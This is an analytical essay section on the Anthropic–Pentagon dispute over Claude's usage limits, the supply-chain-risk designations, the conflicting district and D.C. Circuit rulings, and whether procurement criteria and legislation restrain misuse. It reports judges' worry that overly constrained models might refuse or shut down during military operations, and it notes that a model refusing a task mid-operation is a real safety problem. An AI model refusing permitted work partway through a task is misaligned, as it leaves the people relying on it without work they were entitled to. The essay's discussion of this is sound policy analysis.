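### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to accept "all lawful uses", and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept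 those on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully buy millions of records and have a model profile each person in them.

The Pentagon answered that a supplier should not hold a veto over military decisions. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed that the Pentagon call it in real time to request exceptions. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon in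 *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a supplier's control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations.

If Parnell's statement describes the Pentagon's plans accurately, the two sides disagreed less about what Claude should do than about who should set the limits. The Pentagon has a fair point about elected governments and private companies. Anthropic's concern about reliability is factual, and tests could have helped settle it.

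On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The first option treats the company as a threat to national security, while the second treats it as essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February. It had already offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

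On 27 February Trump used social media to tell every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Within days, agencies including GSA, the Treasury and the State Department began cutting ties. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws.

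### Two courts, two answers

Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, which cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The evidence showed that Anthropic cannot view, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

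Anthropic challenged the other designation in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit upheld it two to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly during military operations.

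Part of the conflict comes from the wording of the two laws. The law before Lin concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "subvert" a system. The 2018 law before the D.C. Circuit also covers acts that "otherwise manipulate" one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. In her view, the majority's reading makes a contractor a supply chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, which supported Anthropic in the case, shares her concern. The two courts also disagree on whether the government retaliated, which the difference in wording does not explain.

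Katsas's fear of a shutdown fits poorly with the evidence before Lin that Anthropic cannot switch off a deployed model. A model can still refuse a task mid-operation because of how its developer trained it, which is a real safety problem. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas called the model unpredictable at the May hearing, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions fit every supplier's models, so they are good reasons to test a model for unexpected refusals before relying on it but weak reasons to exclude one company.

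| Measure | Effect | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of 27 February | Told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Lin blocked it in March and again in August |
| Hegseth's order of the same day | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Lin blocked it in March and again in August |
| Designation under the defence purchasing law | Shut Anthropic out of contracts for national security systems | Lin struck it down in August |
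| Designation under the 2018 supply chain law | Removed Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain | D.C. Circuit upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

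Other parts of the government are buying Claude even though the Pentagon treats Anthropic as a national security risk. On 27 October, GSA announced a new discount agreement with Anthropic for federal agencies. Wilkinson reports that the company's relations with officials outside the Pentagon appear solid.

### Do criteria, courts and laws limit misuse?

Supporters of firm purchasing conditions can reply that officials will always have power over suppliers, and that published, measurable criteria, court review and legislation restrain that power better than case-by-case discretion. The Anthropic dispute partly supports this argument. The Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for about two years and had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while they were in force. In autumn 2025 it began asking Anthropic to drop them, and by early March 2026 it had designated the company a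 security risk.

A measurable criterion, such as the 4% error limit in the benefits specification, leaves an official much less room for interpretation than "unsolicited ideological content". But whoever writes the answer key can still skew the test. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 test claims are borderline, and a minister who wants to cut spending has officials mark all 300 as claims to refuse. An assistant that grants half of them is marked wrong on 150 claims, or 5% of the test, and fails even if it makes no real mistakes, while one that refuses all 300 can pass.

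The ministry could prevent much of this by taking the answers to borderline claims from independent appeal tribunals' decisions. It could also publish the share of test claims marked as granted in the answer key, so that outsiders can compare it with earlier years.

Publishing a rule does not limit the punishment for refusing it. "Any lawful use" was a clear condition, and Anthropic could decline it. The worst damage came from sanctions that went far beyond losing the contract. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes, and Anthropic did not dispute this. A purchasing rule should therefore also state the most that can happen to a supplier who refuses. In the benefits specification, the most that can happen is that the ministry rejects the bid.

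Lin's first order came quickly, 27 days after the social media posts, but the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation, citing the active military conflict. By the time of Lin's order, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner had moved a contract with the Food and Drug Administration to a competitor's model. Anthropic could pay for two lawsuits and had the support of industry groups and civil-liberties organisations that disagree about much else. A small supplier under the same pressure would probably give in without going to court. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the D.C. Circuit's ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

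These cases also protect suppliers more directly than they protect the public. Neither ruling prevents the Pentagon from requiring the next company to allow "all lawful uses" of its model, and another supplier could agree without anyone testing whether its model is safe for those uses.

Carefully drafted legislation can do more. The defence purchasing law requires a written finding that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notice to Congress. These requirements gave Lin something definite to check. The Pentagon conceded procedural errors, and nothing in its record showed which alternatives it had considered. The broad wording of the 2018 law gave Anthropic less protection. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the D.C. Circuit for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. Congress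 could settle the matter by adding a requirement of hostile intent or deception.

Congress could also decide when the government may use AI for surveillance or in weapons. "All lawful uses" would then exclude whatever Congress had prohibited, whichever company supplied the model, and the Pentagon could no longer object that private executives were setting the limits. A majority in Congress may share the president's politics and write poor limits, or none. But it would have to debate and vote on them in public, whereas agencies began dropping Claude within hours of a social media post.
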